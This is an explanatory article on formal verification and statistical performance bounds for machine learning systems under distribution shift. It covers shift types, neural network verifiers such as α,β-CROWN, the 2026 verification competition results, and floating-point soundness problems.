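# Formal verification and performance bounds for machine learning systems under distribution shift

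## Why learned systems are hard to assess

In machine learning, a computer works out a program's behaviour from examples instead of a programmer writing the rules by hand. Spam filters, speech recognition and the perception software of self-driving cars are made this way. Developers usually find out how often such a system errs by testing it on examples that were not used to train it. Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program meets a precisely stated requirement, and work on performance bounds calculates a limit on how often a system will err. Both are harder under distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from those that produced the training and test data.

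### From data to a model

A learned model is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. In supervised learning, developers collect inputs with their correct answers, called labels. For example, each camera image might be labeled according to whether it contains a pedestrian. Training starts with arbitrary weights. The training program runs some examples through the formula, uses a loss function to measure how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps over the whole collection, often many times, until the loss levels off. Reinforcement learning replaces the labels with a reward or penalty after each action.

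The NASA memorandum *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (van Wesel and Goodloe, 2017) describes a learner as a function that takes in data and returns a program. Ordinary reasoning about software works poorly on that program. A reader can establish from a sorting routine's code the properties it has for any list, but a neural network's code is a long run of simple arithmetic that looks much the same whether the network detects pedestrians or tumours. The training data do not determine how the program should treat new inputs either, because many formulas fit any finite set of examples. By the "no free lunch" theorem, no learner beats random guessing on new inputs without some assumption from outside the data. A model can also overfit, reproducing its training examples almost perfectly but doing badly on everything else.

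### What a test score measures

To catch overfitting, developers keep some labelled cases out of training and count the errors on them. The count estimates the model's risk, which is its expected loss on a distribution. A distribution is the pattern of probabilities with which inputs and correct answers occur in a given setting. With f for the model, P for the distribution and ℓ for the loss:

R(f, P) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

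This is the average loss when inputs X and correct answers Y are distributed according to P. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the risk is the error rate. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) equates this error rate with the probability that a system fails on a random demand, a measure in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. "Random" is defined there only relative to some pattern of demands, which software engineers call the operational profile.

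Take a detector that decides whether a camera image contains a pedestrian. Its developers ran it on 10,000 independent labelled test cases and it made 200 errors, an observed error rate of 2 percent. (Independent means that one case carries no information about the next; 10,000 frames from a single drive would not qualify.) An operator now wants to use the detector in another city, with other cameras and other weather. The conditions behind the training and test data are the source distribution, P, and the conditions in the new city are the target distribution, Q. The operator cares about the risk on Q, which splits into parts:

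target risk = observed error rate + (source risk − observed error rate) + (target risk − source risk)

The first bracket reflects chance in which test cases were drawn, and it tends to shrink as developers test more of them. The second bracket is the effect of the shift, and testing more cases from the old city will not shrink it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that low risk in the old conditions implies low risk in the new ones only if some relation between the two environments is stated.

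Suppose a detector is tested on 9,000 daytime and 1,000 night driving images from one city and makes 100 errors in each group. Its error rate is 1.1 percent by day, 10 percent by night and 2 percent overall. If half of the images in a new city are from night driving and nothing else differs, the overall error rate rises to about 5.6 percent, even though the weights are unchanged and the test was conducted honestly. If it snows in the new city but never snowed in the old one, the test results include no error rate for snow, so they cannot be reweighted to estimate the error rate there.

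Test data can misrepresent even the source distribution. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) studies settings where past decisions determined which people have labels. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it approved the loan, and a hospital often learns whether a patient had a disease only if a doctor ordered the test. An error rate from those cases describes only approved borrowers and tested patients.

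### Covariate, label and concept shift

Researchers classify shifts by what changes and what stays fixed. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes (P(x) ≠ Q(x)), but the correct answer for a given input stays the same (P(y|x) = Q(y|x)). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that is trained to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and is then given cartoons. The correct labels are still "cat" and "dog", but the training data contained no drawings.

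Under label shift, the frequency of each class changes but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so P(y) differs from Q(y) while P(x|y) equals Q(x|y). A University of Pennsylvania lecture gives the example of a flu outbreak, in which flu causes the same symptoms as before but more patients have it. A patient with a given fever is therefore more likely to have flu than before the outbreak, and a model trained on data from before the outbreak will underestimate that probability.

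Concept shift changes the correct answer for the same input, so P(y|x) differs from Q(y|x). The same textbook's chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drink names, which vary by region in the United States. A translation system that picks the usual word in one state may pick the wrong one in another.

Papers define the types of shift differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also gives the arrival of a new class as an example of label shift, and uses "concept shift" only for cases where the mix of inputs stays the same. Moving a system to a new setting often causes several types of shift at once. A new hospital, for example, may have a different scanner, sicker patients and different diagnostic habits.

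The classification matters because the kinds of shift differ in what an engineer can check. Unlabelled images from the new city can show that the mix of inputs has changed, but not that the correct answers have. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) called the covariate-shift assumption very strong and untestable. They considered untestability worse for safety, because a system that relies on a false assumption can fail without any sign of it. Ten years later, Ulichney and Coston still list the assumption among those that observable data cannot directly test.

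### Missing specifications, changed conditions and relearning

Distribution shift is one obstacle to assessing a learned system. Another, which arises before deployment, is specifying what the system should do. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a verifier that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property to check. The verifier returns "yes", or "no" and usually a counterexample. For a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, nobody knows how to write the property down. At a 2016 workshop, Mike Wagner of Carnegie Mellon University showed the requirement that a car shall stop for pedestrians in a crosswalk, which is easy to understand but hard to formalize because "pedestrian" has to be defined in terms of pixels. Developers use labelled examples in place of a written specification, hence the slogan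 "data is the new specification", which Bensalem and colleagues repeat. But the examples specify the correct output only for the cases they contain. In 2018 an autonomous Uber car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Arizona. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the perception software had switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", which delayed the braking.

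Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying instead that the whole vehicle must keep a minimum distance from every object. This requirement is easy to write and does not refer to images. Assessing the detector is still necessary, because a proof that the vehicle keeps its distance depends on an assumption about which objects the detector may miss, or how often.

Conditions also change after a system is tested. According to the National Academies, models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lost accuracy on images from other machines, and systems for diagnosing pneumonia and retinal disease did poorly on data from other hospitals or devices. A drone controller trained by reinforcement learning beat the Swiss drone racing champion by half a second, but human champions easily outperformed it after the organisers altered the track slightly. Dietterich (2025) explains in *Integrating machine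 learning into safety-critical systems* that learning theory's guarantees cover only inputs from the same distribution as the training data, and that the error can be arbitrarily large if operation concentrates on a region those data covered poorly. A high confidence score does not rule out such errors. Amodei and colleagues had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings give high confidence scores to wrong transcriptions of noisy speech.

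Once developers freeze a system's weights, the same input yields the same output, and van Wesel and Goodloe see no obstacle in principle to verifying the system in absolute terms. If the system keeps learning in use, every update produces a different program and invalidates the earlier verification. Periodic retraining raises a milder form of this problem. *TRACE* (2026) considers replacing a model with one trained on data from a shifted population. Even under pure covariate shift, the new model's performance on the original hospital's patients can change unpredictably.

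These obstacles need separate remedies. A detector that is no longer updated, on streets that never change, still has no written specification, and even with a perfect specification the operator would not know how often it will snow.

### A limit computed in advance

One proposal is to pair the system with a predictive model or an inequality that takes a description of the new conditions and returns an upper limit on the failure rate. This is a function B such that R(f, Q) ≤ B(c) for every target distribution Q that fits the description c, either always or with a stated probability. The description might be a thousand unlabelled images from the new city, the expected share of night driving, or a limit on how much rain can alter an image. The operator compares B(c) with the highest error rate acceptable for the application, then decides whether to install the detector, restrict it to daytime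 or leave it out.

In June 2016, Amodei and colleagues called for models that could "consistently estimate (bounds on) their performance on novel test distributions". They compared the situation at the time to a brittle, unwritten contract that requires a learned system to perform well only when training and test conditions are identical. That condition is hard to check and rare in practice, so a weaker condition that an engineer can check would be useful. They also noted that estimating failure can be easier than preventing it. For example, a detector may be useless in a blizzard, but a high estimate of its error rate there can still be correct.

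The difficulty is making the bound informative. An error bound of 100 percent holds for every system in all conditions, but it is vacuous. Any tighter bound depends on a description of future conditions, which somebody has to supply. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) models an environment that alternates between calm and crisis, and derives an upper bound on future risk that includes a penalty for a change in the mix of the two. A matching lower bound shows that the penalty is not an artefact of the analysis. However, with training periods of the usual length, nobody can estimate the penalty reliably before deployment, because that would require a forecast of how much crisis lies ahead. Such a bound can therefore limit failures only when combined with knowledge of future conditions.

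The proposal grew out of a short period of activity in the United States. In June 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and Carnegie Mellon University held a public workshop on the safety and control of AI. The university's announcement, *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), said that many technical leaders saw confidence in safety as the main limit on using AI, and that the challenge grows when systems change their own behaviour through learning. The programme in the university's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists Tom Mitchell, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist, and Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain, as speakers at a technical meeting the day before the workshop, on 27 June. Mitchell said there that learning systems pose a new problem because they defy standard pre-testing. In October the White House report *Preparing for the Future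 of Artificial Intelligence* described the move from the "closed world" of the laboratory to an "open world" of unforeseen situations, and called for closer ties between AI and the engineering of aircraft, power plants and bridges.

Seshia and colleagues wrote the first version of their paper in response to the technical meeting's call for white papers. Besides the missing specification, the paper lists the difficulty of modelling an uncertain environment and a system that learns, the lack of efficient proof software, and the lack of a design method that builds in correctness from the start. NASA published van Wesel and Goodloe's memorandum in June 2017. The defence research agency DARPA later funded work on learning systems through its Assured Autonomy programme.

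The memorandum's main contribution is a list of the assumptions behind any verification of machine learning. They fall into four groups, covering the operating environment, the platform (sensors and other hardware), the data and the algorithm. In its worked example, an automatic gearbox that learns when to shift, the assumptions include slopes no steeper than 20 percent, sensor readings accurate to within 5 percent, and a learning procedure that converges. The groups depend on one another. For example, cold weather outside a sensor's rated range spoils its readings, which in turn spoils the data and what the algorithm learns from them. One data assumption is that the cases in use follow the same distribution as the training cases, which the memorandum describes as "always invalid to some degree".

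### What a proof, a bound and a prediction claim

A proof covers every input in a stated set. For the detector, it might establish that changing a particular image's brightness by up to 10 percent never alters the answer. The result holds for those weights and needs no probabilities. It does not establish that the original answer was right, and it does not cover images outside the set. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that anyone will prove a learned model free of failures on a real task, because failures are too easy to find. They argue for statistical guarantees instead.

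A statistical bound limits an error rate, in the form "with 95 percent confidence, the error rate on this distribution is at most x". The 95 percent describes how reliable the procedure is. If many teams each drew 10,000 fresh test cases and calculated the limit in the same way, at most about one in twenty would get a limit below the true error rate. For the detector in its old city, the limit is a little above 2 percent, far higher than the failure rates regulators allow for aircraft. The bound cannot be used to predict which images the detector will get wrong. Applying it to the new city requires an assumption about how the two cities differ, and if that assumption is wrong, the bound may not hold.

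An empirical prediction is a best estimate supported by its record on earlier cases. Ulichney and Coston's method has both empirical and theoretical support. In experiments on eICU, a database of electronic health records, it estimated target risk more accurately than methods that corrected only for covariate shift or only for missing labels. Its theory also gives error margins for large samples if four assumptions hold. If they fail, only the method's record supports the estimate, and the true error rate may exceed it by an amount with no known bound.

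New evidence affects each of these claims differently. One counterexample inside the stated set refutes a supposed proof. A single error is consistent with a bound of 3 percent on the error rate. But 500 errors on 10,000 fresh labelled cases from the new city, a rate of 5 percent, would show that a premise was false or that the original sample was very unlucky. The same 500 errors would show that a prediction of 3 percent was poor, but they would not contradict any guarantee made by its makers.

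## Proving properties of a trained neural network

A neural network verifier takes a network f with fixed weights, a set S of possible inputs, and a property of the output. It tries to prove that f(x) has the property for every x in S. In practice it looks for a counterexample, an input in S whose output lacks the property. If it can show that there is none, it has proved the property.

The most studied property is local robustness. Take one image that the pedestrian detector classifies correctly, and allow every pixel value to change by at most ε. S contains all the images that can result, and the property is that the detector's answer stays the same. A classifier usually computes a score for each class and picks the highest, so the verifier has to show that

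f_correct(x) − f_other(x) > 0 for every x in S and every other class.

The task is then to find a lower bound on this difference and see whether it is above zero.

A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample, or "unknown". A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier, given enough time, always proves the property or finds a counterexample.

### Interval bounds

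A network alternates between linear layers and activation functions. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the products and adds a constant. An activation function then transforms each result separately. The most common one is ReLU(x), which equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise.

Interval bound propagation carries a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every number through the network. For a linear layer with weights W and constants b, let W⁺ contain the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. The new limits are

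l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

A ReLU step turns the limits l and u into ReLU(l) and ReLU(u).

Interval arithmetic can fail to prove a true property of even a tiny network. For example, a network that computes y = x − 2ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1 has the property that y is at most 0.5. This is true because y equals x for negative x and −x for positive x, so the maximum of y is 0. Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, so −2ReLU(x) lies between −2 and 0. Adding x, which lies between −1 and 1, gives a range from −3 to 1, and the upper bound of 1 is too high to prove that y is at most 0.5.

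The output could reach 1 only if x were 1 while ReLU(x) was 0. Interval arithmetic allows this impossible combination because it does not track that both terms depend on the same x. In a deep network the error grows from layer to layer.

### Linear bounds and optimised slopes

A method called CROWN keeps track of the dependence by bounding each ReLU with straight lines instead of constants. If the limits l and u on a unit's input have the same sign, no approximation is necessary, because ReLU(x) is simply x or simply 0. A unit with l < 0 < u is unstable: some inputs in S switch it on and others switch it off. For such a unit,

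λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), for any slope λ from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. The lower line passes through the origin, and the verifier can give it any slope between 0 and 1 without it rising above the curve.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe how CROWN combines these lines in a backward pass from output to input. For an upper bound on the output it works as follows:

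1. Find limits l and u for the input of every ReLU unit, either with intervals or by running the same procedure on the earlier layers.
2. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last layer of ReLU units. Replace each unit by its upper line if its weight is positive and by its lower line if its weight is negative.
3. Substitute the previous layer's formula for the inputs of those units, and repeat until only the network's own inputs remain.
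4. Maximise the resulting linear formula over S. If each input has its own limits, this means taking the upper limit where the coefficient is positive and the lower limit where it is negative.

In the example, ReLU(x) has the weight −2, so an upper bound on y uses the lower line:

y ≤ x − 2λx = (1 − 2λ)x

The largest value of the right-hand side for x between −1 and 1 is |1 − 2λ|. A slope of λ = 0 or λ = 1 gives an upper bound of 1, which is no better than the interval bound. A slope of λ = 0.5 gives an upper bound of 0, which proves the property. The upper line (x + 1)/2 gives the lower bound y ≥ x − (x + 1) = −1. The linear bounds therefore place y between −1 and 0, which is its exact range.

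CROWN fixes the slopes in advance. Its successor, α-CROWN, adjusts the slope of every unstable unit by gradient steps to improve the bound. In the example, a slope of 0.2 gives a bound of 0.6, and α-CROWN would raise the slope from there towards 0.5. Every slope along the way gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop as soon as the bound is good enough. Linear bounds can also limit a network's Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which its output can change with its input. Some statistical bounds on risk require this constant.

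### Splitting into cases

When the bounds remain too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases. Splitting the example at x = 0 gives two cases, neither of which has an unstable unit. The output is x for x ≤ 0 and −x for x ≥ 0. It doesn't exceed 0 in either case, so the property holds.

Branch and bound repeats this on a large scale. The verifier picks an unstable unit, creates one subproblem in which the unit is on and one in which it is off, and computes new bounds for each. It discards every subproblem whose bounds prove the property and splits the others again. If it finds a counterexample, it stops. Once all units are fixed, the network is a linear function and the verifier can settle the subproblem exactly, so the search eventually ends. β-CROWN builds the on-or-off conditions into the bound through extra multipliers. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, this avoids solving a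 separate optimisation problem for each subproblem, and a graphics processor can bound thousands of subproblems at once. The combined program is called α,β-CROWN.

The number of cases can double with every unstable unit. A network with 300 ReLU units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Better programming will probably not remove this obstacle altogether, because the 2017 Reluplex paper proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but nobody has found a fast method for solving any of these problems, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all.

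The proof translates 3-SAT, a known NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, the expression 1 − ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 if the example clause is true and 0 if it is false. To rule out fractional inputs, the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. An input that makes every clause expression equal 1 and every one of these second expressions equal 0 exists exactly when the clauses have a solution. A verifier that could quickly answer every question about every ReLU network could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

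Incomplete methods avoid the exponential search. Intervals, CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting run in time polynomial in the size of the network, and they remain sound. However, they sometimes return "unknown", as CROWN would in the example with a slope of 0. The user then cannot tell whether the property is false or the bound is too loose to prove it.

Loose bounds are a particular problem for transformers, the architecture behind language models. A transformer's attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) starts from an existing method that bounds each product qk from above with a single plane. If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, the plane is q − k + 1. At q = 1 and k = −1 it gives 3, although the product is −1. A second valid plane, −q + k +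 1, is exact at that point but equally loose at the opposite corner. The smaller of the two is at least as tight as either plane everywhere, but it is not linear. Liu and colleagues write this minimum with a ReLU, since min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), and then bound the ReLU with the usual lines with adjustable slopes. This gave tighter results than the earlier method in most of 1,400 tasks on ten sentiment classifiers. They still describe transformer verification as being at a very early stage.

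### The 2026 competition

Developers compare their tools at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which began in 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven ranked tools and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools on 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won again, as it had every year since 2021.

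An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong result loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing. When results conflict, a tool that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. On each benchmark the best tool gets a score of 100 and the others get proportional scores, so the maximum total is 2,400.

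| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
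| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The winner settled 94 percent of the instances. Vibecheck placed second and had no wrong results. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, which did most of the work.

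The penalty for errors is limited because a benchmark score cannot fall below zero. NeuralSAT finished fourth despite 94 wrong results, 86 of them on a single benchmark of sentence classifiers, where it scored zero. Most of Agate's errors came from a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. The proof column also mixes different kinds of claim. SobolBox only samples and searches the input set, and its developer describes its positive results as "high-confidence but unsound".

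SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then runs CROWN and α-CROWN without branch and bound, gives an idea of what splitting contributes. It found 85 percent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 percent as many proofs. The proof figure somewhat understates what incomplete methods can do, because several benchmarks exclude images that CROWN could verify easily. For the same reason, the share of instances a tool solves does not estimate the share of ordinary images it could handle.

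The benchmarks differ greatly in size and difficulty. The next table gives the winner's results on eight of them.

| Benchmark | Networks | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 300 neurons each | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 128 hidden units | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16 (image classification) | 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
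| TinyImageNet (image classification) | 3.6 million parameters | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs (weights of +1 or −1) | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Challenging certified training | six convolutional networks | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

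The ACAS Xu networks advise pilots how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Each has five inputs describing the positions and motion of the aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. The ten properties checked on these networks cover ranges of the inputs instead of small changes to a recorded example. In the original work, some proofs took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds each, many in about two seconds. The 47 counterexamples are also useful because each is a specific situation in which a network breaks a stated rule.

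The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier, for changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, with two or three layers, but the winner left 77 of the 200 instances unresolved. This was even though the architecture had been simplified and each pixel value could change by only 1/255 of its full range. Difficulty depends more on how many units the allowed changes make unstable and how tightly lines can enclose the network's other operations.

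Most benchmarks involve small changes to individual inputs. Some properties are closer to engineering requirements. For example, one benchmark requires checking whether predicted settings for a power grid can break limits on voltages or line flows by more than a tolerance. Another, on distribution shift, uses a learned distortion of handwritten digits instead of pixel noise.

### Certified accuracy

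A network's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the answer. Ordinary networks have low certified accuracy, so developers use certified training. This adds a worst-case loss, computed from interval bounds, to the usual loss in order to train the network towards weights that make it easier to verify.

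The competition report by Ladner and colleagues gives figures for six networks considered state of the art. Verification used α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

| Dataset and largest change per pixel value | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
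|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 8/255, the standard-width network correctly classifies 57.19 percent of unaltered images, and the verifier can certify 35.49 percent. The standard accuracy is far below the well over 90 percent that ordinary training reaches on CIFAR-10. A better verifier could raise the certified figure only to 36.83 percent, even if it proved every case that timed out, so most of the gap between standard and certified accuracy reflects real counterexamples.

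The results at 2/255 are less clear. The true share of robust images lies between 66.04 and 72.62 percent for the standard network and between 60.28 and 74.61 percent for the wide one. The wide network has lower certified accuracy but may be more robust.

Certified accuracy gives an operator a limited form of the advance guarantee they want. On the 10,000 test images, changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 cannot raise the first CIFAR-10 network's error rate above 64.51 percent. For new images from the same source, this limit needs an allowance for sampling error, and it does not apply in a new city.

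### Memory limits

Verification needs far more memory than running the network. The graphics processor has to store the coefficients of the linear bounds as well as the weights, and branch and bound adds a separate set of slopes for every subproblem. The weights of a single layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs already take about 4 gigabytes.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to split the computation across two processors, using techniques from the training of large models. With tensor parallelism, each processor holds half the weights and half the bound coefficients, which cut peak memory on a wide network with one hidden layer from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per processor. To limit communication, their version replaces some linear bounds inside deeper networks with intervals. The resulting bounds were still sound, but on a six-layer network they moved by more than 700 units, which made them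 useless.

Their second technique stores half the weights on each processor and assembles one full layer at a time. The arithmetic does not change, so the bounds were identical to the last bit. Without branch and bound, peak memory fell by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks. With branch and bound on a small digit classifier, dividing the weights saved nothing, because the weights took 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. They conclude that future work should divide the slopes instead.

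More memory solves only part of the problem, because the number of cases still multiplies. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier with a sampling mode for networks too large for exact analysis. This mode needs only ordinary runs of the network, but its guarantees are probabilistic. The verifier can also prove that a property holds for all weights within stated limits, whereas an ordinary proof no longer applies once the weights change.

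### How a proof can be wrong

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claimed proof is harder to check, and the competition mostly relies on other tools to refute false ones, but they sometimes fail to. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported proofs for all of the vision transformer benchmark, and no other participant could find a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024, *SoundnessBench*).

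In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of the same benchmark, compared with 123 for the next tool. The benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also made ten errors on other benchmarks, which is another reason to wait for independent confirmation. ACT still received the full 100 points under the scoring rules, while α,β-CROWN received 61.5.

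Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark to catch such errors. They randomly altered training inputs and trained networks to misclassify these altered inputs by a small margin, while answering correctly on any other alteration that a standard attack could find. They discarded every planted counterexample that a stronger attack found, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. They mixed these with ordinary instances so that developers could not answer "false" every time. A verifier that claims to have proved the property for one of the 206 is certainly wrong. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

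The 2026 competition included 60 instances of this kind. NeuralSAT had eight errors on them, α,β-CROWN had one, and Vibecheck and PyRAT had none. Another benchmark translates 100 logical formulas with known answers into networks, much as described above for 3-SAT. SuperSimple had 14 errors on that benchmark and CORA had one. Such tests can expose bugs but cannot show that a verifier has none. It is safer for the verifier to write out its proof so that a separate program can check every step. Some tools already do this, and Ladner and colleagues name it as a long-term goal for the competition.

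Rounding is another source of error. Computers store most numbers as floating-point numbers with a limited number of digits, while properties and most proofs refer to exact real numbers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that fell outside the input set by up to a small tolerance. Suppose a property holds for brightness changes of up to 10 percent but fails at 10.00001 percent. One tool could prove the property, another could "refute" it with an input just outside the set, and the organisers might accept both answers.

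The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the set. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of the software and check the output. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample refutes any claimed proof. If it does so only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that claimed a proof. This procedure makes the decisions reproducible, but borderline cases still depend on rounding because the reference run also uses floating-point numbers.

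The same gap affects a network in use. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in a common 64-bit format with rounding down. There, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware can add the same numbers in a different order on each run, so a network may give slightly different outputs for the same input.

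Szász and colleagues prove that a correct bound on a network's exact output need not contain the computed output. They also deliberately built networks that behaved completely differently from the verified model in a particular computing environment, and every verifier they tested missed the difference. More precise arithmetic in the verifier does not help, because the proof would still be about the exact model. In ordinary networks, the differences are usually tiny and mainly threaten proofs with a margin close to zero. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known limit, as one solution.

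In *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, Urban and Miné (2021) conclude from the tools used for aircraft software that soundness has to include floating-point computations. They accept tools that are sound only for idealised numbers, provided this limitation is stated. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness on ordinary processors, but Szász and colleagues know of no method that is sound when the order of operations varies at random.

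Verifying the program code itself, including its rounding, would close much of the gap, but current tools do this poorly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports how general software verifiers did on 912 such tasks. In the basic configuration, CBMC answered 371 correctly but reported 121 violations that did not exist. PeSCo produced ten false proofs. ESBMC made no errors but settled only 162 tasks and ran out of time or memory on the other 750.

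## Proving behaviour under described changes in conditions

Most of the proofs described so far allow each pixel value to change by a small amount, independently of the others. Fog, a tilted camera and a new hospital scanner change images differently. Fog can change thousands of pixels by a large amount, but they change together, in a pattern that depends on the distance to each object. A pixel limit wide enough to include a foggy street would also include images in which the pedestrian is no longer visible, and no useful detector could pass that test. Verification therefore requires a narrower description of the images that fog can produce. For changes that have no simple formula, researchers train a second network to produce the changed images.

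### Learning a set of changed images

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start from pairs of images that show the same scene before and after a change. They train a generator g, which takes the original image x and a short list of numbers z, called latent variables, and returns a changed image. Nobody assigns a meaning to the latent variables. They come to encode whatever distinguishes one change from another, such as the direction of the light. The set of changed images is then

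S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ}

where ‖z‖ is the length of z as a vector and δ is a radius that the user chooses.

Their generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, an encoder takes both images of a pair and compresses the change into values of z, which the generator uses to rebuild the changed image. A penalty keeps these values close to a range that another network predicts from the original image alone. After training, the user can discard the encoder and pick any z near the middle of that range.

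Wong and Kolter learned one such set from 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital corruption applied to CIFAR-10 photographs. They learned another from about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. Their certificates rely on random sampling, so they hold only with high probability.

### Verifying the generator and classifier together

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, obtained deterministic proofs. They connected the generator's output to the classifier's input to form a single network f(g(z, x)). For a fixed image x, only z varies, and the verifier tries to prove that the answer is correct for every z within the radius δ.

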